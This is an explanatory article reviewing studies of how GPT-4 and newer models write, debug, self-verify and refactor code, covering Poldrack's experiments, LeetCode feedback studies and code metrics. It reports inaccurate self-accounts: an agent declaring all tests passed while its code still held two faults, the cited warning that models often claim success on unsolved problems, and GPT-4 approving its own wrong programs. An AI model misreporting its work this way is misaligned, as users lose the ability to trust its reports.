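GPT-4's formula for the drift rate looks plausible at a glance because, like the real one, it takes a fourth root and uses the accuracy and the variance. But Poldrack and colleagues wrote that the formula "bore little resemblance" to the real one and called it a hallucination, the usual word for false content that a language model presents as fact.

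Suppose a person answers 80.2 per cent of the questions correctly, with a mean response time (M) of 0.723 seconds and a variance (V) of 0.112. The published formulas give a drift rate of 0.10, a boundary separation of 0.14 and a nondecision time of 0.30 seconds. In GPT-4's formula, V/M² is 0.214, so the denominator is −0.786 and the program has to take the fourth root of a negative number. NumPy, the Python library the code used, returns "nan" ("not a number").

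Other realistic data would give the same result. If the evidence starts halfway between the boundaries, as the EZ method assumes, the variance of the model's response times is never more than two-thirds of the squared mean, so the denominator of GPT-4's fraction is always negative. Even if the drift rate were positive, anyone who was right more than half the time would get a negative boundary separation, which is impossible because boundary separation is a distance.

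The prompt also mistakenly asked for the starting point, which the EZ method assumes rather than estimates, and omitted the nondecision time. But these mistakes don't explain the errors in the other two formulas. Poldrack abandoned the problem, and the paper counts it as a failure.

### A wrong model that made good predictions

GPT-4's mistake in problem 18 was harder to notice. Poldrack asked for a Python class that fits a hurdle model, a statistical model for counts that include a lot of zeros. *Zero-augmented models*, a topmodels guide for users of the statistics language R, gives an example that counts 4,406 people's visits to a doctor. Of these people, 683 made no visits, but an ordinary Poisson model, the simplest standard model for counts, predicted only 46.

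A hurdle model divides the question in two. One part gives the probability, p, that the count is zero. The other describes the size of the count once it is above zero. If f is an ordinary count distribution such as the Poisson, the model is

P(0) = p

P(y) = (1 − p) · f(y) / (1 − f(0)) for y = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The first part has already dealt with the zeros, but f also gives some probability to zero. Dividing by 1 − f(0) corrects for this by scaling up the remaining probabilities so that they add to 1. Statisticians call the result a zero-truncated distribution.

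GPT-4's program fitted a binary model and a count model separately, then combined their predictions. Poldrack and colleagues called this incorrect and contrasted it with fitting both parts together by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. They found the same approach of separate fitting in several public programs on GitHub, and GPT-4 may have learned it there.

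However, fitting the two parts separately can be correct. The probability p affects only whether a count is zero, and the parameters of f affect only the sizes of the positive counts, so maximising the likelihood of each part separately gives the same answer as maximising them together. The R function that topmodels describes fits them separately by default. Perktold, in *Hurdle and truncated count models*, describes the same procedure for Statsmodels, a Python library that has included hurdle models since version 0.14. A correct fit does require the count part to be zero-truncated and to use only the positive counts. Poldrack and colleagues' description is consistent with a program that used an ordinary count model instead. According to the slides, at one stage of the conversation GPT-4 had used linear regression, which is not a count model, for the positive values.

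An invented example shows why this kind of mistake is easy to miss. Suppose half of all counts are zero and the rest follow a zero-truncated Poisson distribution with a rate of 1. The positive counts then average 1.58. A program that fits an ordinary Poisson model to them will estimate the rate as 1.58 instead of 1. It will also imply that about 21 per cent of the people with positive counts have a count of zero, which is impossible. Its predicted average count over everyone is still correct, at half of 1.58, or 0.79. A researcher who checks only the predicted averages will therefore not notice that the rate is badly wrong.

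Poldrack compared the predictions of the Python program with those of a reference version in R. The mean squared error, the average squared gap between predicted and actual values, was 5.20 for Python and 5.05 for R, which the paper describes as fitting "nearly as well". According to the slides, Poldrack got this result only after further debugging of his own without GPT-4, a kind of work that the count of prompts leaves out. In an earlier comparison, the error was 7.75 for Python and 108.97 for R, and both scripts changed before the final comparison.

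### What the 72 per cent counted

The hurdle model is one of the 23 successes. The appendix lists it as solved after four prompts, although the paper's text calls the method incorrect. This fits the slides' definition of success, since the program ran and its output was close to what Poldrack wanted, but it means that a program only had to produce plausible output to count as a success. Without the hurdle model, the count is 22 of 32, or 69 per cent.

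Some of the other 22 programs may contain similar mistakes, because the definition of success did not require a check like the comparison with R that exposed the fault in the hurdle model. A few prompts did include such a check, such as Problem 15, which asked GPT-4 to compare its results with those of an established library. For most of the other problems, Poldrack had to rely on his own reading of the code and output.

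Poldrack also chose the problems, wrote the prompts and graded the results. Another grader might have judged some programs differently, and a different set of 32 problems could easily have produced a different score. He was new to writing prompts but knew the subjects he asked about well. A student with the same prompts might have accepted the made-up diffusion formula, or not known which paper to point GPT-4 to.

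He also ran each problem only once, and chance affects what a model writes. In Better Code, Better Science, Poldrack gives a later model, GPT-4o, the same one-sentence prompt in two separate chats, asking for a function that computes a linear regression. One reply adds the intercept, the constant term that most regressions need. The other leaves it out, so its function gives wrong results unless the user has already added an intercept to the data.

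Poldrack and colleagues answered the concern about prompting by calling their results a lower bound on GPT-4's performance. They wrote that their prompts were "almost certainly suboptimal", and other researchers had shown that asking a model to reason step by step could improve its answers to complex problems. The argument is reasonable for effort, since someone with better prompts and more than five minutes could probably have got acceptable output for more of the 32 problems. But better prompts would not correct a lenient grade, so the share of problems for which GPT-4 wrote a fully correct program could be lower than 72 per cent.

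### A larger study with an automatic grader

*Evaluating a large language model's ability to solve programming exercises* (Piccolo, Denny and colleagues, 2023) also counted attempts in a conversation, but a computer did most of the grading. The 184 Python exercises came from an introductory course at Brigham Young University in bioinformatics, the analysis of biological data by computer. The study tested the January 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. A person pasted each exercise into ChatGPT and copied its code into the course's automatic grader, which required the output to match the expected output exactly. ChatGPT had up to ten attempts at each exercise.

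The person played a naive programmer who wanted working code but could not say much about the code. They most often replied that the output was wrong (44 times), repeated the original exercise (30) or gave the error message from a crash (26). They suggested a small change to the code only seven times and never supplied code of their own.

ChatGPT solved 139 exercises, or 75.5 per cent, at the first attempt. It had solved 166 (90.2 per cent) within three attempts and 179 (97.3 per cent) within seven. It still had not solved the other five after ten. Google's chatbot Bard, which Piccolo and colleagues tried on 66 of the exercises, solved half at the first attempt and 68 per cent within ten.

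The older GPT-3.5 solved twice as large a share of its tasks at the first attempt as GPT-4 did in Poldrack's experiments. The most likely reason is the difference in tasks. For the exercises that ChatGPT solved, the instructors' own solutions had a median length of six lines, not counting comments. The exercise prompts were long and precise, with a summary of each test and usually its expected output, whereas most of Poldrack's prompts were one to three sentences long. Only one exercise had an official solution close in length to Poldrack's programs, at 61 lines, and it was among the five that ChatGPT never solved.

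The two ways of grading also lead to different mistakes. On 17 exercises, ChatGPT's logic was correct but the output had the wrong form, such as "Number of worms in the last box: 5" where the automatic grader required "5". A person would probably have accepted these answers. Another program, meant to measure the share of a DNA sequence made up of the letter pair CG, failed only the test in which that share was exactly 10 per cent. Someone checking only that the output was reasonably close could easily have passed it. The automatic grader was sometimes too lenient as well. It accepted two programs that did not fully follow the instructions, including one that used a loop instead of the required regular expression, a compact notation for text patterns.

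Neither Piccolo and colleagues nor Poldrack and colleagues compared feedback with the same number of fresh attempts, so it is hard to tell how much the conversation itself helped. Piccolo and colleagues noticed that restating the original exercise often worked better than discussing the faulty code. For 13 exercises, they sent the original prompt again or asked for a different approach, and ChatGPT eventually solved 11 of them. A repeated prompt gives the model little new information, so some of these successes may be due to chance, as in pass@k. On six exercises, ChatGPT's later code no longer addressed the original task, which suggests that a long conversation can also do harm. Poldrack and colleagues left open whether starting a new chat would have solved some of the problems on which their conversations failed.

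Poldrack later co-wrote *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science* (Bridgeford, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), which advises researchers to abandon a conversation that has filled up with failed attempts and start again with clearer instructions. He and his colleagues base this advice on their own experience with the tools rather than on a scored experiment.

### Fewer prompts with coding agents

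The number of prompts is a less useful measure for coding agents, which are programs that let a language model edit files, run code and act on the results. An agent can see an error message and try again by itself, so one prompt may cover several rounds of correction that Poldrack had to request one at a time in 2023.

In Better Code, Better Science, Poldrack describes a session in summer 2025 with Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic. He wanted a program to calculate correlations between the columns of two large tables. After he approved a plan, the agent wrote 21 tests and then code that passed them all. The new method was slower than NumPy's standard one for tables with fewer than about 2,500 columns, so he asked the agent to have the program use the standard method for those tables.

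The agent made the change and reported that all the tests passed. Bridgeford and colleagues warn that models often report success on problems they have not solved, and advise researchers to read the code and test it independently. When Poldrack read this code, he found two faults. The program compared the limit with the total number of columns in both tables, when it should have used the number in the wider table. If the user supplied only one table, the program passed it to the standard method twice. He described both faults in one prompt, and the agent corrected them and added a test for the first.

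## Finding, fixing and explaining errors

In Poldrack's conversations with GPT-4, either Poldrack or a Python error message usually revealed that something was wrong, and GPT-4 then had to fix it. Debugging as a whole requires noticing an error, working out its cause and changing the code without breaking anything else. Explaining working code requires some of the same knowledge, but there is no error to find. Early studies often reported a single overall judgment of all four abilities, although GPT-4 was much better at some than at others.

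### Questions and programs in Java

In *OpenAI's GPT4 as Coding Assistant*, Moussiades and Zografos (2023) gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same seven Java tasks. They wrote the tasks themselves because they assumed the models had been trained on the public test sets.

Three of the tasks were questions a programmer might have while writing code. One asked whether a Java function can take another function as an argument, and another asked how "default" methods differ from other methods that contain working code. The third was about the line below, which gave the programmer one true-or-false value instead of the expected two.

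```java
System.out.print(s==s1+" "+s.equals(s1));
```

Java evaluates `+` before `==`, so it joins `s1`, a space and the result of `s.equals(s1)` into one string, compares `s` with that string and prints a single value. A human expert judged both models' answers to all three questions satisfactory, so the questions were too easy to show a difference between the models.

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did perform differently on the programming tasks. Moussiades and Zografos asked for a tic-tac-toe game made of five named parts, including a computer player that takes a winning move if it has one and otherwise blocks the opponent's. They specified the parts to prevent either model from reproducing a game from its training data. GPT-4's first program worked. GPT-3.5's first program did not compile, its second had a logical error, and its third worked.

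Next they asked for a player that uses minimax, which looks ahead through the possible sequences of moves, assumes that the opponent will always choose the best reply, and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. It never loses at tic-tac-toe. GPT-4 wrote a working minimax player at once. GPT-3.5 kept producing one that was easy to beat, even after several corrections, and eventually suggested looking for a ready-made version on GitHub. Many such versions are public, because minimax for tic-tac-toe is a standard exercise, so the test's unusual specification gave only limited protection against contamination.

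### A power function and the size of its errors

The remaining programming task was to write a function that raises a real number to a whole-number power as precisely as possible. Moussiades and Zografos barred the models from using Java's built-in function, `Math.pow`, and then used it as the standard of comparison. Both models wrote nearly the same program, based on repeated squaring. To calculate b^9, for instance, the program squares b three times to get b^8 and then multiplies by b, which takes four multiplications instead of eight.

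Java usually stores real numbers as "doubles", which hold about 16 significant digits. It rounds any longer result to a nearby double, and several roundings in a row can make the final answer slightly wrong. Moussiades and Zografos found such differences between the results of the models' function and `Math.pow`, and told both models that they were "significant". In their first example, 502^9, the two results differed by 268,435,456.

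The correct value of 502^9 is 2,024,573,063,252,673,153,152,512. `Math.pow` was about 104 million too low and GPT-4's function about 164 million too high, so `Math.pow` was slightly closer. Neighbouring doubles of that size are 2^28 (268,435,456) apart. The two results therefore differed by the smallest possible amount, about one part in 7.5 quadrillion. In the second example, 504^9, the results differed by the same amount, but the correct answer lies exactly halfway between them, so both were about 134 million off. The usual rule for breaking ties in computer arithmetic selects GPT-4's result.

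The average errors also need careful interpretation. Moussiades and Zografos tested every base from 500 to 1,000 with exponents from 0 to 9, left out the cases where the two functions agreed, and averaged the remaining differences. The average difference for the models' first functions was 23.6 billion. The largest answers in the test are around 10^27, where neighbouring doubles are 137 billion apart, so the average is only about a sixth of one rounding step for those answers. Dividing each difference by the size of the correct answer would have given a much more useful score.

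When Moussiades and Zografos asked for more precision, GPT-3.5 switched to a Taylor series, which approximates a function by adding many terms. Its average error rose to 2.23 × 10^25, almost exactly the average of the correct answers for exponents 1 to 9, so a function that always returned zero would have scored about the same. GPT-4 kept repeated squaring but did the arithmetic with BigDecimal, Java's class for high-precision decimal numbers. Its average error fell to 2.30 × 10^9, about a tenth of what it had been, and rounding by `Math.pow` may account for some of the remaining error.

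The result for negative exponents is puzzling. The correct answers are all tiny, the largest being 1/500, or 0.002. GPT-4's first function had an average error of 1.7 × 10^−22. For the second function, Moussiades and Zografos give 2.17 × 10^−2, or about 0.022. Taken literally, this means that the request for more precision made the function much less accurate, with an average error more than ten times the largest correct answer. They nevertheless concluded that GPT-4 had significantly improved the function's accuracy.

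A misprint is more likely. Java uses the paper's "E" notation only for numbers below 0.001 or very large ones, so it would print 0.0217 as an ordinary decimal. The exponent has probably lost its last digit. An exponent of −23 would mean the error had shrunk, and −22 would mean it had grown slightly, but the published figures don't show which is correct.

### Two programs with known faults

In both debugging tasks, the prompt announced that the program was faulty, so neither task tested whether GPT-4 would notice.

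One program was meant to delete every "Black" from a list of six colours, but it crashed. It counted the items only at the start, then stepped through that many positions even though each deletion shortened the list. Updating the count at every step would have stopped the crash but left a subtler fault. After a deletion, the next item moves into the gap and the program skips it, so if two "Black"s are adjacent, the second is not deleted. The list in the prompt had no adjacent "Black"s, so a test on that list would have missed this fault. GPT-4 offered two repairs, and both avoid it. One steps back a place after each deletion, and the other works from the end of the list to the beginning.

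The other program merged two sets of numbers. It should have printed 1, 2, 3, 4, 0, 5, 6 but printed 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 0, 0, 0, 0. This happened for two reasons:

- Before adding a number, the program checked whether the set already contained it, but it looked one place too far. Java fills a new array of whole numbers with zeros, so the program found a zero in the first unused place and skipped the real 0.
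- A function called `resize` returned a shortened copy of the array, but the program ignored the copy and kept the original, with its unused places still at the end.

GPT-4 explained and repaired both faults. It also reported a third, that `resize` could not make an array longer. This is true, but the program never needs a longer array, so this limitation did not cause the wrong output. GPT-3.5 made the worse mistake of reporting that `resize` did not copy the elements, which it does.

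Moussiades and Zografos wrote that the extra comments were wrong but the repaired programs worked. The merged array has ten places and the correct answer has seven numbers, so the program has to shorten the array. Yet they report that both models rewrote `resize` so that it could no longer shorten an array, and that this program does not need it to. Either they misdescribed the new `resize`, or the repaired program did not print the expected output.

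Two bugs are far too few to estimate a success rate, but the second shows why a repair and its explanation should be marked separately. GPT-4's code worked, but its explanation would have sent a student looking for a fault that did not matter.

### Error messages on LeetCode

Hou and Ji measured how much feedback attempts helped GPT-4 solve LeetCode problems. In a feedback attempt, the model tries again after receiving the error message or failed test from its last attempt. They collected 100 problems from 25 contests and based their main results on the 84 released after GPT-4's training cutoff. GPT-4 had up to five attempts at each problem.

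They compared six ways of prompting. The first and simplest was to repeat the same question and ignore any errors. The second did the same but left out the worked examples. The third asked for five different solutions in one reply. In the fourth, the feedback condition, a person pasted LeetCode's error message into the next prompt. The fifth added OpenAI's code interpreter, so that GPT-4 could run its program on the examples before submitting it and on the failed tests afterwards. In the sixth, GPT-4 translated its Python program into another language. The table gives the results for Python.

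| Way of prompting | Easy (21) | Medium (36) | Hard (27) | All 84, first attempt | All 84, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question repeated | 18 (86%) | 21 (58%) | 4 (15%) | 35 | 43 |
| Repeated without examples | 18 (86%) | 19 (53%) | 4 (15%) | 27 | 41 |
| Five solutions in one reply | 19 (90%) | 19 (53%) | 2 (7%) | 31 | 40 |
| Error messages | 20 (95%) | 28 (78%) | 5 (19%) | 35 | 53 |
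| Error messages and running code | 21 (100%) | 31 (86%) | 9 (33%) | 47 | 61 |

Hou and Ji report that the best method improved on simple repetition by 16 per cent for easy problems, 48 per cent for medium ones and 120 per cent for hard ones. These are relative gains, and the 120 per cent represents only five more problems solved.

The fairest comparison is between repeating the question and supplying error messages, because Hou and Ji used the same first answers for both. Those answers solved 35 problems and left 49 unsolved. Repeating the question solved 8 of those 49, while supplying error messages solved 18. LeetCode's messages are unusually helpful, though, since they can include the input on which the program failed and the correct output. A programmer would need a good set of tests to provide the same information.

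The code interpreter helped mostly before the first attempt was scored, because GPT-4 could use it to test its program. With the interpreter, GPT-4 solved 47 problems at the first attempt, 12 more than without it. An "attempt" with the interpreter could therefore include several corrections that the count leaves out.

In *Leveraging Print Debugging to Improve Code Generation in Large Language Models*, Hu, Kuang and colleagues (2024) varied how much information GPT-4 received about its errors. On 39 medium LeetCode problems, it solved 15.3 per cent without any debugging, 20.5 per cent when it was told only that its program was wrong, and 25.6 per cent when it was shown the failed test. When it was also asked to explain its code line by line, it solved 23.1 per cent, one problem fewer than with the failed test alone.

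In the best method, at 41.0 per cent, GPT-4 did what programmers often do and added commands that printed the values of variables while the program ran, then compared those values with what the failed test required. GPT-4 kept finding new solutions with this method for up to seven rounds, while the other methods gained little after the first. None of the methods helped with the 40 hard problems, of which GPT-4 solved 5 per cent every time. According to Hu and colleagues, when GPT-4 failed on these it had usually misunderstood the question or chosen the wrong algorithm, and information about a single failure does little to correct that.

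### Where GPT-4 placed in contests

Hou and Ji also tested GPT-4 on 26 past contests from LeetCode and a similar site, GeeksforGeeks, using the prompting method that worked best. It placed above the 90th percentile of human contestants in 18 of them and above the 85th in 21. In three LeetCode contests with more than 18,000 participants, it reached the top 100.

These rankings make GPT-4 look better than it was because of how they treat time. LeetCode ranks contestants by points and breaks ties by time. A contest has only four problems, which allow at most 16 different scores, so thousands of people can have the same score. Hou and Ji counted each of GPT-4's attempts as one minute and added LeetCode's five-minute penalty for each failure. A problem that GPT-4 solved on its second attempt therefore counted as seven minutes, and one that took all five attempts counted as only 25. On GeeksforGeeks,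 they gave GPT-4 the place of the highest-ranked human with the same score.

GPT-4's ranking above the 90th percentile partly reflects its speed, which is a real advantage, but does not show that it solved harder problems than 90% of contestants. Most of the other models placed around the 60th percentile, even though none of them solved more than 40 of the 84 LeetCode problems within five attempts. OpenAI's own test on Codeforces had put GPT-4 below the 5th percentile, but that test used different contests and scoring and gave the model much less help between attempts.

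### Repairing a program or starting again

Asking a model to fix its program takes time and money that could go to a new attempt. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared repair with new attempts on 300 problems from APPS, a 2021 collection of programming problems that range from introductory exercises to competition tasks. GPT-4 wrote a program, a computer ran the tests, and GPT-4 then received the error message, explained what had gone wrong and wrote a new version. The baseline was the ordinary pass@k for the same total number of programs, all written from scratch.

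The result depended on the split between first programs and repairs. With ten separate first programs and one repair for each that failed, GPT-4's success rate was 1.05 times its rate with 20 fresh programs. With two first programs and ten repairs for each, it was 0.97 times the rate for 22 fresh ones. In the best arrangement, repair gave an 8 per cent advantage. This is probably because a fresh program may use a different method, while ten repairs of one program often keep the same bad idea. More first programs raise the chance that one of them is nearly right.

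Hou and Ji found a larger advantage for feedback, with 53 problems solved against 43. One possible reason is that they let GPT-4 build on up to four earlier failures, while Olausson and colleagues allowed only one round of repair on each program. Another is that APPS is old enough that some of its problems may have been in GPT-4's training data, which would make fresh programs more successful than usual.

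Olausson and colleagues then tested whether GPT-4's explanations were limiting its repairs. They took 40 of its failed programs and collected two explanations of each from a group of 16 human programmers and two from GPT-4. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs for every explanation, so only the source of the explanation changed.

| Difficulty | Repairs that passed, GPT-4's explanation | Repairs that passed, human explanation |
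|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 33.3% | 52.6% |

Repairs were about 1.6 times as likely to work with human explanations as with GPT-4's own, and four times as likely on competition problems. Olausson and colleagues read all the explanations and found 32 of GPT-4's 80 to be clearly inaccurate, against 7 of the 80 from people. People expressed doubt in seven cases, and GPT-4 never did. Very few of the human explanations contained code that GPT-4 could have copied. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-4 was better at repairing a fault than at finding its cause. It doesn't show that human help was worth the time, because nobody recorded how long the programmers spent on each explanation.

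### Approving its own wrong programs

In all these experiments, tests had already shown that the program was wrong. Often there are no tests, and a user might instead ask the model whether its code is correct, which researchers call self-verification. *Fight Fire with Fire* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied this mainly with GPT-3.5 but repeated part of the work with GPT-4.

GPT-4 wrote solutions to the HumanEval problems in Python and Java, repaired 164 faulty Java programs, and completed unfinished programs in which it was easy to leave a security hole. Yu and colleagues then asked it about each result in two ways. They used a neutral question, such as whether the code did what the description required, and a leading prompt, which stated that the code was wrong and asked whether this was true. To decide which programs were really wrong, they ran tests on the solutions and repairs and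 a security scanner on the completed programs. Three developers also reviewed the repairs and the completed programs.

| What GPT-4 checked | Faulty ones | Caught, neutral | Caught, leading | Sound ones | False alarms, neutral | False alarms, leading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its Python programs | 36 | 9 | 23 | 128 | 5 | 19 |
| Its Java programs | 38 | 17 | 23 | 126 | 8 | 23 |
| Its repairs | 28 | 10 | 19 | 136 | 27 | 55 |
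| Its completions, for security holes | 15 | 4 | 12 | 34 | 5 | 23 |

After the neutral question, GPT-4 approved 27 of its 36 wrong Python programs. Its verdicts on the Python programs were right 80 per cent of the time, slightly better than the 78 per cent it would have scored by approving all 164, of which 128 were correct. On the repairs, it gave 119 correct verdicts, fewer than the 136 it would have got by approving everything.

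With the leading prompt, GPT-4 caught more errors but also rejected many more correct programs. Of the 74 repairs it rejected, only 19 had failed. The wording of the question thus strongly affected the answer, and a user could not tell from a single reply which kind of mistake GPT-4 was making. Some of the apparent false alarms on the HumanEval problems may have been correct, since that benchmark's original tests let a good number of wrong programs through, but this would not explain the wrong programs that GPT-4 approved.

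Yu and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to write a test report on each program. In these reports, it caught only 3 of the 36 wrong Python programs and none of the 38 wrong Java programs.

### GPT-4 and human tutors

*Generative AI for Programming Education* (Phung, Pădurean and colleagues, 2023) offers the most direct comparison of the four abilities. It used 25 faulty Python programs, between 4 and 31 lines long, that people had submitted to GeeksforGeeks. There were five programs for each of five beginners' problems. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two experienced human tutors all did the same tasks. The tutors also judged the results, but neither judged their own work.

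| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Tutors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the program | 68% | 88% | 100% |
| Explain the bug correctly | 40% | 70% | 94% |
| Give a good hint with a correct explanation | 18% | 66% | 92% |
| Give the same marks as the judge | 10% | 16% | 52% |
| Explain a line of a working program | 72% | 84% | 92% |

GPT-4 came closest to the tutors when it explained a line of working code. It repaired buggy programs more often than it correctly explained their bugs. The gap may be slightly smaller than the table suggests, because an explanation automatically counted as wrong if the accompanying hint was incorrect. GPT-4 could solve all five problems from scratch, so its failures to explain the bugs were not due to the exercises being too hard for it.

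GPT-4 changed an average of 36.6 tokens per program when fixing errors, compared with 19.0 for the tutors, even though its prompt included two instructions to make as few changes as possible. A beginner who gets back a largely rewritten program may have trouble seeing what the mistake was.

Marking was by far GPT-4's weakest task. It had to award points out of 100 for format, speed, memory use, and correct results on ordinary and unusual inputs, which meant spotting failures without a test to reveal them. GPT-4's total differed from the judge's by an average of 23.5 points, mostly over whether the results were correct. The tutors disagreed with each other by 9.0 points on average and gave identical marks only 52 per cent of the time, so even a perfect marker might not have scored much higher than that. With 25 short programs and two judges who were also contestants, small differences in the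 table mean little, but the gaps in marking and in explaining bugs are too large to dismiss.

Tian, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT the Ultimate Programming Assistant*, asked ChatGPT to explain correct and incorrect student programs. Even when a program contained errors, ChatGPT could describe what its author had meant it to do. Tian and colleagues saw this as a promising way to work out what a program's correct output should be, but it could easily mislead someone who wants to know what the code really does. ChatGPT might describe the faulty median function shown earlier as "returns the median of a list", which is what its author intended but not what it always does.

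### Debugging with current models

Newer models find simple faults far more reliably. For *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (October 2026), Daxerer, Glock and colleagues introduced 610 faults into correct solutions to 144 LeetCode problems. Each fault was in a single line, such as a wrong variable or a number that was off by one. Agents based on Sol 6.1, Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 read the problem and the faulty program and had to name the line. They found between 98.2 and 99.9 per cent of the faults without running any code.

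Because the models might have recognised the public solutions, Daxerer and colleagues automatically rewrote the programs in five ways, such as renaming variables, restructuring loops and adding useless code. The lowest score on the rewritten programs was still 96.7 per cent. Running the code removed more than 60 per cent of the remaining errors for the two weaker agents, but used about 15 to 27 times as many tokens when the prompt encouraged it. When running the code was optional, the agents still got most of the benefit, usually by trying the program on a few inputs instead of stepping through it line by line.

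The prompt stated that the program contained exactly one bug, so the test measured whether an agent could locate a fault, not whether it could notice one. The agent only had to choose the most suspicious line of a program that was typically about 13 lines long before the rewriting. Programs that are wrong from the start can be much harder to repair. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026), GPT-5.2, a somewhat older model, fixed 67.7 per cent of human-written bugs but less than 20 per cent of the bugs in faulty programs written by two smaller language models. Feedback from tests still made a large difference, several generations after GPT-4. With a record of what happened in the unit tests, GPT-5.2 fixed 45 to 50 per cent of the smaller models' bugs.

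Newer models also still change more code than a repair needs. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) scores repairs by the share of changed lines that needed changing, with some allowance for small extras. GPT-5.1-Codex's repairs passed the tests in 76.1 per cent of 5,751 cases, but on average only about 40 per cent of its changes were necessary, although the prompt had asked for minimal edits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed about as often, at 75.7 per cent, and 72 per cent of its changes were necessary.

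## Readability of code that GPT-4 rewrote

Refactoring means rewriting code that already works to make it clearer or easier to maintain. It goes further than a bug fix, which should leave most of a program alone. Fowler (2004), in *Definition Of Refactoring*, adds that the software must keep the same "observable behavior".

Poldrack and colleagues had noticed that GPT-4's programs looked much more readable than the research code they had seen or written. In their second experiment, they asked GPT-4 to refactor other people's files, then used two standard tools to compare the files before and after.

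### Measuring code without running it

One of the tools was Flake8, a linter for Python. Flake8's *Error / Violation Codes* includes warnings about modules that a program imports but never uses and names that it uses but never defines. An undefined name can crash the program and an unused import is usually harmless, but each counts as one message.

The other tool measures size and structure, and Radon's *Introduction to Code Metrics* defines the measures. A logical line contains exactly one statement, so splitting a long statement over three lines doesn't change the count. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through the code, which equals the number of decisions plus one. Each `if`, `for`, `while`, `and` and `or` adds one, but an `else` adds nothing because the matching `if` already counts.

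The faulty median function shown earlier contains no decisions, so its complexity is 1. This version also handles lists with an even number of items:

```python
def median(numbers):
    ordered = sorted(numbers)
    middle = len(ordered) // 2
    if len(ordered) % 2 == 0:
        return (ordered[middle - 1] + ordered[middle]) / 2
    return ordered[middle]
```

The `if` raises the complexity to 2, and there are now six logical lines instead of four. The function still crashes on an empty list, and a check for that would raise the complexity to 3. Lower is supposed to be better on both measures, so the version that gives wrong answers scores best.

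Radon also calculates measures that Maurice Halstead published in 1977. They depend on the number of operators in the code, such as `+` and `*`, and the number of operands, which are the names and values that the operators act on. For example, `width * height` and `width + height` together contain two different operators, used once each, and two different operands, used twice each. That makes six items in total, of four different kinds.

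- The volume is the total number of items times the base-2 logarithm of the number of kinds, or 6 × 2 = 12.
- The difficulty is half the number of different operators times the average number of uses of each operand, or 1 × 2 = 2.
- The number of "bugs" is the volume divided by 3,000, or 0.004.

Halstead's "bugs" metric, meant to estimate how many errors a program contains, is only the program's Halstead volume rescaled. A rewrite with a smaller volume therefore has fewer "bugs" even if it introduces a real one.

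### 274 files from GitHub

Poldrack and colleagues downloaded more than 2,000 Python files from GitHub, at most one from any project. They discarded files that contained other programming languages or non-English text, looked machine-generated or deliberately obscured, had no functions, or were shorter than 200 tokens or longer than 2,500. This left 274 files, about one in eight. The slides for their later talk give the prompt, which asked GPT-4 to refactor the code to be "more readable, adding or rewriting comments as needed".

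| Measure | Original | GPT-4's version | Cohen's d | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linter messages per line | 0.237 | 0.089 | 0.50 | below 0.001 |
| Maintainability index | 70.3 | 74.1 | 0.33 | below 0.001 |
| Logical lines | 46.0 | 43.4 | 0.27 | below 0.001 |
| Mean cyclomatic complexity | 3.46 | 3.28 | 0.18 | 0.006 |
| Halstead difficulty | 3.21 | 3.09 | 0.16 | 0.012 |
| Halstead "bugs" | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.13 | 0.045 |
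| Number of comments | 7.81 | 7.09 | 0.08 | 0.196 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if GPT-4's rewriting had no effect on average. Poldrack and colleagues adjusted the p-values because they tested several measures at once. A value below 0.05 is usually considered significant. Poldrack and colleagues write in the text that all the Radon measures changed significantly, but in their table the change in the number of comments is not significant.

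The table also labels the scores as medians, while the text calls them means. The scores for lines and comments must be means, since the median of whole numbers is always a whole number or ends in .5.

Linter messages fell the most, from about one for every four lines to one for every eleven. A language model was also least necessary for this improvement. Poldrack and colleagues mention that ordinary formatting tools such as black can bring code into line with the standards, and they expected GPT-4 and black together to do better than GPT-4 alone. They did not report results for black alone, so it's unclear how much GPT-4 added.

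### The size of the changes

Cohen's d compares a difference with the variation in the data. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. When the same files are measured twice, one way to calculate d is to divide the average change by the standard deviation of the changes across files. The published p-values fit this method. With 274 files, a d of 0.08 gives a test statistic of 0.08 × √274, or 1.32, and a p-value of about 0.19, close to the 0.196 in the table.

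The average file lost 2.65 logical lines, but the effect size (d) was 0.27, which means the standard deviation of the changes was about 10 lines, so many files must have become longer. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 39 per cent of the files grew, and about 31 per cent had more linter messages per line than before. These shares are rough, because real changes in code probably don't follow a bell curve closely.

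The change in complexity was also small in practical terms. Radon grades functions from A to F and gives an A to any function with a complexity of 5 or less. The average complexity was well within that range before GPT-4 rewrote the code.

### What the maintainability index rewards

The maintainability index is meant to sum up in one number how easy a program is to maintain. It dates from 1992, as van Deursen (2014), in *Think Twice Before Using the “Maintainability Index”*, explains. Paul Oman and Jack Hagemeister took a number of systems from Hewlett-Packard, written in C and Pascal, and had engineers rate how maintainable each one was. They calculated 40 different measures for every system and used regression to find the combination that best matched the ratings. The version in Radon is

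MI = 100 × [171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln L + 50 sin √(2.4C)] / 171

where V is the Halstead volume, G the cyclomatic complexity and L the number of lines of source code. C is the percentage of lines that are comments, treated as an angle in degrees and converted to radians. Radon replaces any negative result with 0, and higher scores are better.

Since the prompt asked for comments, the weight of comments in the formula matters a good deal. Suppose a file has a volume of 500, a complexity of 3 and 60 lines, and 5 per cent of its lines are comments. The sum in the brackets is 171 − 32.3 − 0.7 − 66.3 + 22.1 = 93.8, which gives an index of 54.8. Here is how the score responds to some possible changes:

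| Change to the file | Index |
|---|---|
| None | 54.8 |
| Complexity falls from 3 to 1 | 55.1 |
| Comments rise from 5 to 15 per cent | 62.7 |
| Lines and volume both fall by half | 63.5 |

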